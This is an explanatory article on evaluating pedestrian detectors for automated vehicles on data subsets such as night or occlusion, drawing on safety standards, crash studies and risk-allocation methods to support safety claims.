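# Evaluating Machine Learning on Data Subsets to Support Safety Claims in Automated Driving

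## Why an average is not enough for a safety claim

A machine-learning model can do well over a whole test set and still fail often in one condition, such as night, rain or a partly hidden pedestrian. Developers of automated vehicles therefore use subset evaluation, in which they measure the model separately on groups of test data that share a stated condition. Researchers also call these subsets slices or subgroups.

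An automated vehicle needs perception software to detect what is around it before it can plan a path. Most current perception software contains components that engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. A typical one is a pedestrian detector, which takes in a camera image and returns a list of boxes marking where it detects people, each with a confidence score. Other software then decides whether to brake or steer, based partly on that list. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the detector until its boxes agree with boxes that people have drawn, so nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can therefore learn very little about how good the detector is from reading its code, and have to test it.

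### How engineers score a detector

Developers hold some recordings back from training as a test set, and human annotators draw a box around every pedestrian in it. The detector draws its own boxes on the same images, and a program pairs them with the annotators' boxes.

Two boxes almost never coincide exactly, so pairing them requires a rule. A common one uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a real pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. They match if the threshold is 0.5, a frequent choice. If the detector's box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, and the detector is charged with two errors, a missed pedestrian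 and a false detection.

The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to report, and recall is one minus the miss rate. A false detection is a reported object that matches no real one, and precision is the share of reported objects that do match. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the detector returns 970 boxes, of which 950 match, the miss rate is 5%, there are 20 false detections, and precision is about 98%.

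Engineers pick a confidence score below which the software discards a box. Lowering this cut-off reduces misses but increases false detections, so a miss rate means little without the cut-off and the matching rule. When a car is approaching a pedestrian, a miss is usually the more serious error because the car may not brake at all. But a false detection can make it brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind.

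### A detector that passes at 0.83%

Take an invented test set of 100,000 pedestrians, and a limit of 1% on the miss rate.

| Subset | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 |
| Night, in full view | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Night, partly hidden | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Whole test set | 100,000 | 0.83% | 830 |

The detector passes with a figure of 0.83% over the whole test set, but it misses one in five people who are partly hidden at night.

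The overall miss rate is the sum of each subset's miss rate multiplied by its share of the pedestrians: 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.83%. Partly hidden pedestrians at night are 1% of the people in the test set but account for 24% of the misses. Because they are such a small share, their miss rate could rise from 20% to 37% before the overall rate reached the limit.

Those weights reflect the test set, which depends on where and when the team recorded. If the team adds another 90,000 clear-day pedestrians, the overall miss rate falls to 0.67% with no change to the detector. The overall rate can also be lower for the wrong version of a detector. Suppose retraining lowers the clear-day miss rate from 0.5% to 0.3% but raises the rate for partly hidden pedestrians at night from 20% to 30%. On the original test set, the total drops to 750 misses, or 0.75%, so a team that ranks versions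 by the overall rate will choose the retrained one.

A detector with a 20% miss rate has a weakness that somebody has to explain before calling the vehicle safe, even though the chance of hitting someone is not itself 20%. The camera delivers many images a second, and radar or another sensor may still detect a person the camera misses. If each image were an independent draw, the detector would miss the same person five times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. But a parked van or dark coat that causes one miss is still there in the next frame, so long runs of misses are more likely than that.

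### What a safety claim has to cover

A manufacturer's safety claim for an automated vehicle applies only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving function is designed to work. The usual definition comes from the standard SAE J3016. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four engineers at the supplier Bosch, explains that it includes limits of environment, geography and time of day, along with road or traffic features that must be present or absent. If a vehicle's ODD includes city streets at night with cars parked along them, the safety claim covers the 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians.

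Developers defend such a claim in a safety case, a document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results are part of that evidence. Two publications of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shape what developers in the car industry need to show.

ISO 21448, from 2022, concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. Even with a flawless camera, a detector that runs exactly as designed can still overlook a person. ISO 21448 describes this as a chain of cause and effect. A triggering condition, such as darkness combined with a parked van, activates a functional insufficiency in the detector. This causes an output insufficiency, here a missing bounding box, which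 may contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues give an example in which hazardous behaviour does not follow. A detector that has never seen a certain road sign requiring drivers to stop mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, so the car stops anyway.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 set acceptance criteria for the risk at vehicle level, look for scenarios in which the system is hazardous, and reduce the risk in those they find. They must also validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring vehicles in the field. These tasks are a reason to measure performance separately for each condition. A developer who names darkness with partial hiding as a triggering condition, and then claims that the design copes with it, needs a result measured in that condition, which the 0.83% average does not provide.

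The more recent ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), was published in December 2024. It adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle, but it sets no universal pass mark. According to its introduction, AI has too wide a range of uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements on process or product, so the document focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Its topics include refining the definition of the input space, designing metrics and thresholds, analysing a dataset for safety, and testing the AI component. A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has to choose its own subsets, derive its own limits and justify both.

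### The argument against average metrics

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen "safety concerns", or sources of functional insufficiency in a neural network. One is "safety-agnostic performance evaluation", which means judging a network by average metrics such as false negative rates or mean IoU.

They object partly to what goes into the average. Test sets tend to draw heavily on common situations, and many easy cases can hide failures in the few difficult ones. They write that if a test set has too many large, fully visible objects, its mean is an unreliable guide to performance on the road. The worked example has this fault.

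They also object that a standard metric counts every object the same, whereas an engineer assessing risk multiplies how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are. A pedestrian ten metres ahead matters more to the driving task than one two hundred metres away. The average can therefore also make a detector look less safe than it is, if most of its misses are distant people who pose no immediate problem.

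They propose building metrics around the driving task and constructing separate test sets and subsets, which need not match the mix of situations on the road. They would also measure what a per-image average leaves out, such as whether detections flicker from one frame to the next and whether they arrive in time to be useful.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how much averages mislead in practice. The overall figure still has value, because an acceptance criterion such as collisions per distance driven is itself an average over everything a vehicle meets. At some point, a developer therefore has to combine the subset results, with weights that reflect real driving. Abrecht and colleagues also acknowledge that some cases, such as a largely hidden pedestrian, are too hard for any single type of sensor. When a detector fails in such a subset, more training may not fix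 the problem, and the developer may have to add a sensor, slow the vehicle down or take the condition out of the ODD.

### Emergency braking on unlit roads

Real crash data show a similar, though less clear, pattern. Many new cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of a person ahead and brakes if the driver does not react. This is driver assistance, not automated driving, but it also depends on detecting pedestrians. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that pedestrian crash risk was 25% to 27% lower in vehicles with the system. However, she found no evidence of an effect in darkness without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the vehicle was turning.

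The full paper is attached to *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), in which IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), asked the US regulator to require pedestrian braking that works in all light conditions. Cicchino chose car models from 2017 to 2020 on which the system was optional, so that she could compare the same model with and without it. She used police-reported crashes from 18 states. One analysis, based on 1,483 pedestrian crashes, compared crash rates per year of insured driving. The rate was 27% lower with the system (rate ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.86).

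Insurance records do not show how much a car travels in the dark, so for light conditions she needed another method. She compared pedestrian crashes with crashes in which another vehicle had struck the car from behind, an event that pedestrian braking should not influence and that can stand in for exposure to traffic. Only 646 pedestrian crashes had the necessary detail. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer pedestrian crashes with the system than without it:

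| Light | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Daylight | 0.68 | 0.51–0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 0.67 | 0.44–1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 1.32 | 0.75–2.33 |

The IIHS press release *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported "no difference" in crash risk on unlit roads at night. The data do not quite support that, because only about 70 of the 646 crashes (11%) happened on unlit roads in the dark, and the interval for the effect there runs from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling. Cicchino did find that the effect in unlit darkness differed from the effect in daylight (p = 0.03). That is moderate evidence, from a study that also split its crashes by speed limit and by turning.

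According to IIHS and HLDI, unlit darkness accounted for 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of the fatal ones. An average over crashes of every severity gives this subset a weight of only 14%, well below its share of fatal crashes.

Larger crash studies have since given less clear results. They come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the US regulator pool their data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used about 17,000 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. It estimated an overall reduction of only 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%, and found no difference by light condition, though its analysts warned that they may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness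 of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), estimated reductions of 8.5% overall and 10.0% for crashes with fatal or serious injuries, again with wide intervals. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined lighting and other factors in 7,447 crashes, and only the age of the driver and the age of the person struck were statistically significant. However, that study looked at how common equipped vehicles were among the crashes and did not measure effectiveness directly.

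The gap between day and night is easier to see on test tracks. When IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its daytime pedestrian test in full darkness, performance generally fell. The exception was a car that relied on radar alone, which did about as well in the dark as by day but had the worst daytime performance of the eight. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that in the institute's first official night ratings, four of 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that newer systems do better, avoiding 60% of collisions in the American Automobile Association's night tests in 2025, compared with none in 2019.

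The overall benefit is well supported, but its size is disputed. The failure on unlit roads is plausible and agrees with track tests of that generation of cars, but the crash evidence for it comes from about 70 crashes. Crash records also cannot show whether the detector, the headlights or the braking was at fault. Small subsets often leave this kind of doubt. Before testing, a developer should ask how much data would resolve it.

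### Finding faults and supplying evidence

Engineers compute miss rates by subset for two purposes, and the purpose decides how careful they have to be.

During development, engineers look for faults. They can test hundreds of subsets, focus on the worst, collect more recordings of that kind, retrain the model and test again. A rough estimate from fifty pedestrians may be enough for them to decide where to look next, and a false alarm wastes a few days of work.

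A safety case needs a result that supports a specific claim, such as that the detector misses no more than a given share of partly hidden pedestrians at night. If the claim is wrong, vehicles go onto the road with a weakness that their maker has ruled out. The team therefore has to choose the subset, the matching rule and the limit before it sees any results. It also needs enough data to bound the true miss rate, from recordings not used to build the detector.

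This last condition is easy to break. Abrecht and colleagues describe how nearly identical images from one recorded sequence can end up in both the training data and the test data, and how information leaks even from a withheld test set when developers evaluate successive models on it. Suppose the team from the worked example spends three months on its night-time problem, tests each new version on the same 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians, and reduces the miss rate from 20% to 4%. The detector has very likely improved. But the team kept the changes that improved the score on those 1,000 people and dropped the rest, so the miss rate for other partly hidden pedestrians at night is probably higher than 4%. To put a figure in the safety case, the team has to record new pedestrians. If the detector fails on the new recordings and the engineers use them to repair it, they will need another set.

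## Deciding what to claim and setting a limit for each subset

Before the team records new pedestrians, it has to write down what it wants the results to prove. Subset results can support three different claims about a detector, and a detector can satisfy one while failing another.

### Three claims

The average claim is that the mean error rate, with each subset weighted by its share of real encounters, does not exceed a limit. If *w* is a subset's share, *e* its error rate and *L* the limit, then the sum of *w* × *e* over all subsets must be at most *L*. To test this, the team needs *w* and *e* for every subset. The claim suits an acceptance criterion that is itself an average but, as in the 0.83% example, it can hold despite a very high error rate in a rare subset. If a subset makes up 0.1% of encounters, a detector can miss every person in it and add only 0.1 percentage points to the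 mean.

The per-subset claim is that the error rate in each subset is below a limit for that subset. This claim rules out the detector just described, but the team has to justify every limit and collect enough data to test it, including for subsets whose conditions are hard to find on the road. The list of subsets also has to be complete, since a condition that nobody listed has no limit. If the subsets cover the whole ODD without overlapping, and the limits average no more than *L*, a detector that satisfies the per-subset claim also satisfies the average claim.

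The parity claim is that no subset is much worse than the rest, for example that the highest miss rate is at most two percentage points above the lowest. This claim is natural when the subsets are groups of people, such as children and adults. On its own, it does not show that a detector is safe, because a detector that misses 30% of pedestrians in every subset satisfies it. Improving the detector can even make the claim false. If retraining cuts the clear-day miss rate from 4% to 1% and leaves the night rate at 5%, the gap grows from one point to four, although nobody is worse off.

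Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the risk in a single scene or scenario from the average risk a system poses to society, and hold that developers must consider both. For a detector, that means making a claim about performance on each subset and a claim about average performance. Developers may add a claim of parity across subsets, but it does not replace either of these.

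### From collisions per kilometre to a failure rate

Developers who follow ISO 21448 start from the whole vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct an example from Annex C of the standard, about emergency braking that triggers for no reason. The developers first pick a benchmark, the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. They divide the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. With invented figures of one trillion kilometres and one million collisions, the rate is one collision per million kilometres. The system must brake needlessly no more often than that, and a safety factor can make the criterion stricter. The benchmark is cautious because most needless braking does not end in a crash, but it is also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause.

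This gives a criterion for the vehicle but not yet for a detector. To derive one for the detector, the developers need to know how often the vehicle meets the situation in which the detector matters. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows this step in almost the simplest possible setting. An imaginary car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. Its perception system repeatedly estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes fully once an estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is longer than the braking distance, so the system makes several estimates while the car can still stop in time. The car hits the object only if all of these estimates are too high.

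The expected number of collisions is then the number of objects multiplied by the probability of failing to brake for each one. Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km, and road data show fewer than one object per 100 km. The car then meets at most 1,000 objects in 100,000 km, so the limit on the probability of failure is 0.001. The bounds on the object rate and the failure probability are statistical and could each be wrong, and their chances of error add up in the conclusion.

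Errors in successive frames are related, but nobody knows exactly how. To check a limit of 0.001 using single frames, Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which all the estimates fail together. The probability of a collision then equals the failure rate of the most reliable estimate, so the team only needs to show that one estimate in the approach fails less than 0.1% of the time.

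A system that meets this condition is safe enough, but one that does not may still be safe enough. A proof that a car is unsafe instead uses the favourable assumption that the errors are independent. With six estimates per approach, each would then have to fail about 32% of the time before the car exceeded the target (0.32 to the sixth power is about 0.001). A failure rate per frame between 0.1% and 32% is therefore not enough to determine whether this car is safe.

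The example is meant for teaching and is not claimed to be realistic. It also leaves out false braking, which is harmless on the example's road because the analysis includes no following traffic. An analysis for a real car would bound how often the triggering conditions for false braking occur and how often the system then brakes.

### Why one missed frame is not yet a hazard

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) extend this reasoning to more realistic perception, with a method that can accommodate subsets. They start with a bound on the probability that the detector's errors cause a crash, and treat it as a risk budget to divide up.

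They first divide the budget among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would lead to a crash in it, such as waiting to turn left and overlooking an oncoming car for several frames. They reserve part of the budget for patterns that the analysis missed. The risk from one pattern is the product of how often the situation arises, how often the error sequence then occurs, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.

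A better detector mainly changes the middle factor, so Salay and colleagues split that factor further by perception condition. Perception conditions, such as rain, poor light or unusual colours, make errors more likely without changing what the vehicle has to do. The rate of the error sequence is the weighted mean of its rates under each condition. For each condition, a formula links the error sequence to the error rate in single frames, which a team can measure on a subset of test data.

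The case study covers one pattern, a stopped car ahead. The detector processes ten frames a second from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, and the vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h. The detector's output goes to a tracker, software that follows objects over time, which drops a car only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A collision becomes unavoidable only if braking is then interrupted for about half a second, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach that lasts at most 55 frames.

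They tested the detector on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight, and separated crowded scenes from the rest:

| Scenes | Frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on miss rate | Bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes. Yet these scenes, at most 4.3% of the total, contribute 89% of the combined bound, because with only 67 frames the true miss rate could be much higher than the measured one. The cheapest way to improve this safety argument may be to record more crowded streets without changing the detector.

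The combined bound is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres, which gives one crash per 5,000 km. No manufacturer could accept that rate, but it is an upper bound based mostly on pessimistic inputs. For example, they count every sequence of 14 misses as a crash, although some would be harmless.

However, the formula optimistically assumes that misses in different frames are independent. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one in one frame is likely to keep missing it. If the detector missed a given car either in every frame or in none, the bound for uncrowded scenes would be 6.7% instead of 0.00115%.

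### An allocation with numbers

The same steps, here with invented figures, produce limits for the three groups of pedestrians in the 0.83% example. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one collision per million kilometres from missed pedestrians, and the vehicle has to brake for a pedestrian 1,000 times in that distance. It is then allowed to fail in 0.1% of encounters overall. Suppose also that real encounters divide 90:9:1, as the test set did. The team splits the one permitted collision among the subsets, then divides each subset's share by its number of encounters to get its limit.

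| Subset | Encounters per million km | Collisions allowed | Limit on failed encounters | Limit on misses per image, if independent | Detector's misses per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 900 | 0.5 | 0.056% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Night, in full view | 90 | 0.3 | 0.33% | 33% | 2% |
| Night, partly hidden | 10 | 0.2 | 2% | 43% | 20% |

To convert the limit on failed encounters into a limit on misses per image, the team needs to know how the vehicle uses the detections. Suppose the camera takes ten images in the time available, and the vehicle brakes if the detector reports the pedestrian in at least three. An encounter then fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in eight or more images. If the misses are independent, the detector could miss a partly hidden pedestrian in 43% of images and still stay within the limit, because eight or more misses out of ten would be rare. The detector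 in the example passes easily in all three subsets.

Now suppose the detector misses a given person in all ten images or in none. The limit per image is then the same as the limit per encounter, and the detector exceeds it in all three subsets, by a factor of six to ten. The actual limit per image lies between these two cases. A team can avoid guessing it by replaying whole recorded approaches and counting how many fail, though it then gets one data point per approach instead of ten.

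The limit also depends on assuming independence in an aviation example. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a limit for a detector that warns taxiing pilots of no-entry signs. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in 0.02% of taxi operations. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of twelve images. If misses are independent across images, the detector can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the 0.02% target. Pai sets the requirement at 10%. If the detector always found the sign in either all twelve images or none, the limit per image would have to be 0.02%.

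The team also has to choose how to divide the budget among subsets. In the table, the vehicle may hit a partly hidden pedestrian at night in 2% of encounters, 36 times the rate allowed on a clear day, because such encounters are rare. If they happened only once in ten million kilometres, the same share of the budget would allow a failure rate of 200%, which is no limit. The team therefore needs a ceiling for each subset that does not depend on how rare the subset is. For example, it could base the ceiling on how often an attentive human driver would fail in the same encounter.

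### The objection that the standards are vague

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. According to the paper, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle-level criterion down to components but "stays vague on how to accomplish that", and ISO/PAS 8800 does not help because it assumes this breakdown has already been done. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise find that ISO 21448 "offers minimal quantitative guidance". An article in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* points out that the quantitative methods appear only in Annex C, which is informative (ISO, 2022), so developers do not have to follow it.

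The objection is fair, even though one formula would hardly fit everything the standard covers, from emergency braking to driverless cars. Two manufacturers can start from the same criterion, arrive at limits of 2% and 43% for the same subset, and both say they followed the standard.

Several groups have proposed ways to fill the gap. Yu and colleagues derive perception requirements from the acceptance criterion. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate the vehicle's failure rate from perception errors. Werling and colleagues multiply the rate of a scenario by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, a collision and an injury, then solve for the probability of hazardous behaviour that the injury budget allows.

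They also show how much the limit for one detector depends on the rest of the vehicle. In an illustrative example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Showing this by testing the whole car would take around 100,000 successful stops. Each sensor can therefore have a much looser limit than it would need if the car relied on it alone. Here too, the looser limit depends on independence, which may not hold because a person in dark clothing behind a van may be hard for more than one sensor to detect.

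### Which metrics can be split

A limit for each subset only makes sense for a metric that the team can compute in each subset. The miss rate is the easiest because labels such as "night" and "partly hidden" place every real pedestrian in the test set in one subset. The overall miss rate is the average of the subset rates, weighted by the number of real pedestrians in each subset, so the weights stay the same when the team changes the detector.

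Precision is also a weighted mean, but it is harder to work with because each subset's weight is its share of the detections, which depends on where the detector draws boxes. If a new version of the detector draws more boxes at night, the night subset gets more weight.

A false detection also can't always be assigned to a subset. If the subset is defined by a property of the whole image, such as night or rain, the false detection belongs to the same subset as its image. But "partly hidden" is a property of a real pedestrian, and a false detection matches no pedestrian. Suppose the detector finds 8,820 people in full view at night and 800 who are partly hidden, and also returns 200 false detections. If the team counts all 200 against both subsets, precision is 98% for people in full view and 80% for those partly hidden. If the test set had a tenth as many partly hidden people and the detector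 found 80 of them, precision for that subset would drop to 29% even though the detector had not changed.

A better measure for a safety claim is the number of false detections per kilometre or per hour, split only by conditions that apply to the whole scene. This rate does not depend on how many pedestrians are present, and it fits a criterion for needless braking that is expressed as a distance. If a team needs to split by object, it can use a known property of the false box itself, such as its estimated distance from the car.

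Average precision, a standard score in detection research, cannot be calculated for a whole dataset from the scores of its subsets. In one common version, a program ranks all detections by confidence, records the precision at each correct one, and averages these values over all real objects. Suppose there are two pedestrians in the daytime data, and the detector finds them with confidence 0.9 and 0.8 and makes a false detection at 0.7. Both correct detections rank above the false one, so the daytime score is 1. At night, it finds two pedestrians at 0.6 and 0.5, with a false detection at 0.4, and the score is again 1. In the combined ranking, the daytime false detection comes before both night-time pedestrians, so the precision values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8. The combined score is 0.89, lower than in either subset.

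The score also averages over many confidence cut-offs, whereas a vehicle in operation normally uses one. Like Abrecht and colleagues, Salay and colleagues object that standard metrics also count harmless errors. They would count only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern. In their case study, this pattern is the detector missing the car directly ahead, regardless of how it handles other cars.

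### Limits that a regulator sets by condition

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which the U.S. Department of Transportation adopted on May 9, 2024, has requirements that apply separately in daylight and darkness. It requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. The rule concerns driver assistance and its tests cover the whole car, so it contains no limit for a detector.

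eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires at least 2,000 lux of ambient light for daylight tests and at most 0.2 lux for dark tests. Testers run the dark tests with the headlamps on lower beam and again on upper beam. The car must not touch the pedestrian mannequin in any of these conditions, so good results by day cannot make up for a collision at night. This is a per-subset claim with the same limit for every subset. The standard also limits needless braking. In a test with a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

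The test conditions leave gaps. Daylight tests require about 2,000 lux or more and darkness tests about 0.2 lux or less, which excludes dusk and most lit streets. The tests also exclude rain, fog, wet surfaces and dirty sensors. Passing shows that a car can stop for a mannequin on a test track, but it does not establish a low miss rate among real pedestrians.

As of early December 2026, major carmakers still have until September 1, 2029, to comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking rule. On November 24, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031. The proposal is still open for public comment, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests the change is final. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February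 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

NHTSA bases its proposed delay on subset results. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it especially confounding because the same department is trying to speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

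## Choosing the subsets

The three subsets in the allocation above were given. In practice, a team builds subsets from attributes, such as light or occlusion (how much of a person is blocked from view). It divides each attribute into values, such as day and night, and each combination of values defines a subset. The team therefore has to decide which attributes matter, how many to combine, and where to set the boundaries between values.

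### Where the attributes come from

Most teams start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, because the safety claim covers exactly those conditions. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sorts them into scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as rain and light, and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the vehicle itself. Developers have to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the scenarios cover.

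An earlier British specification, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), uses the same three groups and suggests numerical bands. For example, it defines heavy rain as 7.6 to 50 mm an hour and night as less than 1 lux of ambient light. BSI withdrew the document in March 2025, but it shows a limit of such lists, because it treats all attributes as equally important and has none for whether a pedestrian is partly hidden. A team that took its subsets only from this taxonomy would miss the weakest subset in the 0.83% example.

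An ontology can fill that gap. It is a formal description of the things in a domain, their properties and how they relate. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) notes that traffic ontologies for generating test scenarios have focused on driving behaviour and neglected perception. In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications* (2022), Herrmann, Witt and colleagues propose a way to build an ontology for perception that includes features important to neural networks. They used it to create a synthetic test set for a situation like those in Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests. If an ontology describes people by age and height, each permitted combination is a separate group, and every person it can describe belongs to exactly one group. However, nobody has settled how detailed an ontology should be, according to *Outline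 of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024).

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask what could make the detector fail and turn each answer into an attribute. This yields the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 covers, so every subset has a reason to be tested. The list can get long. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* presents CV-HAZOP, a checklist of more than 1,000 "visual hazards" that may matter in test images.

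Crash statistics show where people get hurt. For example, a large share of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads, which is a good reason to put unlit roads and lit streets in separate subsets. But most recorded crashes involve human drivers, whose weaknesses differ from a detector's. A detector might mistake a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian, which few drivers would do.

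Other attributes come from the physics of the sensors. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, added artificial faults to nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They put dirt on the camera lens at three severity levels, switched off one of five radars, and deleted a chosen share of the LiDAR points. A team working only from the ODD could easily leave out a dirty lens, because it is a condition of the vehicle and not of the road. Different sensors can also need different bands for the same weather. BSI notes that "visibility" relates to human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so a fog band chosen for a camera may not suit radar.

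Fairness is a reason to test groups of people separately, even when no physical hazard suggests doing so. In an example from the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, a model performs consistently poorly on dark-skinned pedestrians. Such a group needs its own result even if it accounts for few encounters, because its members face the higher risk every time they cross a road.

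### Six attributes make 4,096 subsets

Suppose the team chooses light, weather, distance, occlusion, clothing and age, with four values each. Combining all six gives 4⁶ = 4,096 subsets. The table shows how few of the 100,000 pedestrians in the example test set would fall in each subset, even if they were evenly divided.

| Attributes combined | Number of subsets | Pedestrians in each |
|---|---|---|
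| One | 24 | 25,000 |
| Two | 240 | 6,250 |
| Three | 1,280 | about 1,560 |
| All six | 4,096 | about 24 |

Pedestrians are distributed very unevenly in real recordings, so a few of the 4,096 subsets would contain thousands of them and many would be empty. If the team wanted 300 pedestrians in each subset, it would need at least 1.2 million in total. A seventh attribute with four values would quadruple that minimum.

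Testing one attribute at a time takes the least work, but it can hide a failure that occurs only when two attributes combine. Suppose 9,000 of the clear-day pedestrians in the example are also partly hidden, and the detector misses 1% of them. The miss rate is then 3.8% for all pedestrians at night and 2.9% for all who are partly hidden. Neither figure shows that the detector misses 20% of pedestrians who are partly hidden at night.

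Testing every pair of attributes reveals this failure. It takes only 240 subsets because each pedestrian belongs to 15 of them, one for each pair of attributes. A failure that occurs only when three attributes combine can still be hidden in the average for a subset defined by two.

### What pairwise coverage guarantees

In pairwise coverage, software testers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied this to a scenario in which a child crosses against the traffic lights. Their ten attributes had 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after they ruled out wet or icy roads without reflections. A program covered all 321 remaining pairs with 21 tests, and all triples with 73. When they picked 21 combinations at random, they missed about 28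 pairs, and it typically took around 100 random picks to cover every pair.

They also used the method to look for gaps in existing data. The validation images of Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, covered 82.9% of the pairs of object types they checked, partly because none of the images had a tunnel label.

Pairwise coverage guarantees that the test set contains at least one example of each pair. It does not measure the error rate, since a detector that finds the one partly hidden pedestrian at night might miss the next five. Gladisch and colleagues state that they are interested in individual tests, not in an aggregate statistical result. The method is based on studies of conventional software, which found that most faults depend on one input or on two together. The experiments by Gladisch and colleagues measured coverage, so they do not show whether the failures of neural networks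 follow the same pattern. For a safety case, pairwise coverage is a useful check on the data before the team measures miss rates.

### Merging and ranking

A team can also merge values that it expects to cause the same kind of failure, such as dawn and dusk. It should do this before seeing results and give a reason, because merging can hide a weak subset. If the team merges the two night subsets in the example, which have miss rates of 2% and 20%, the merged subset has a miss rate of 3.8%.

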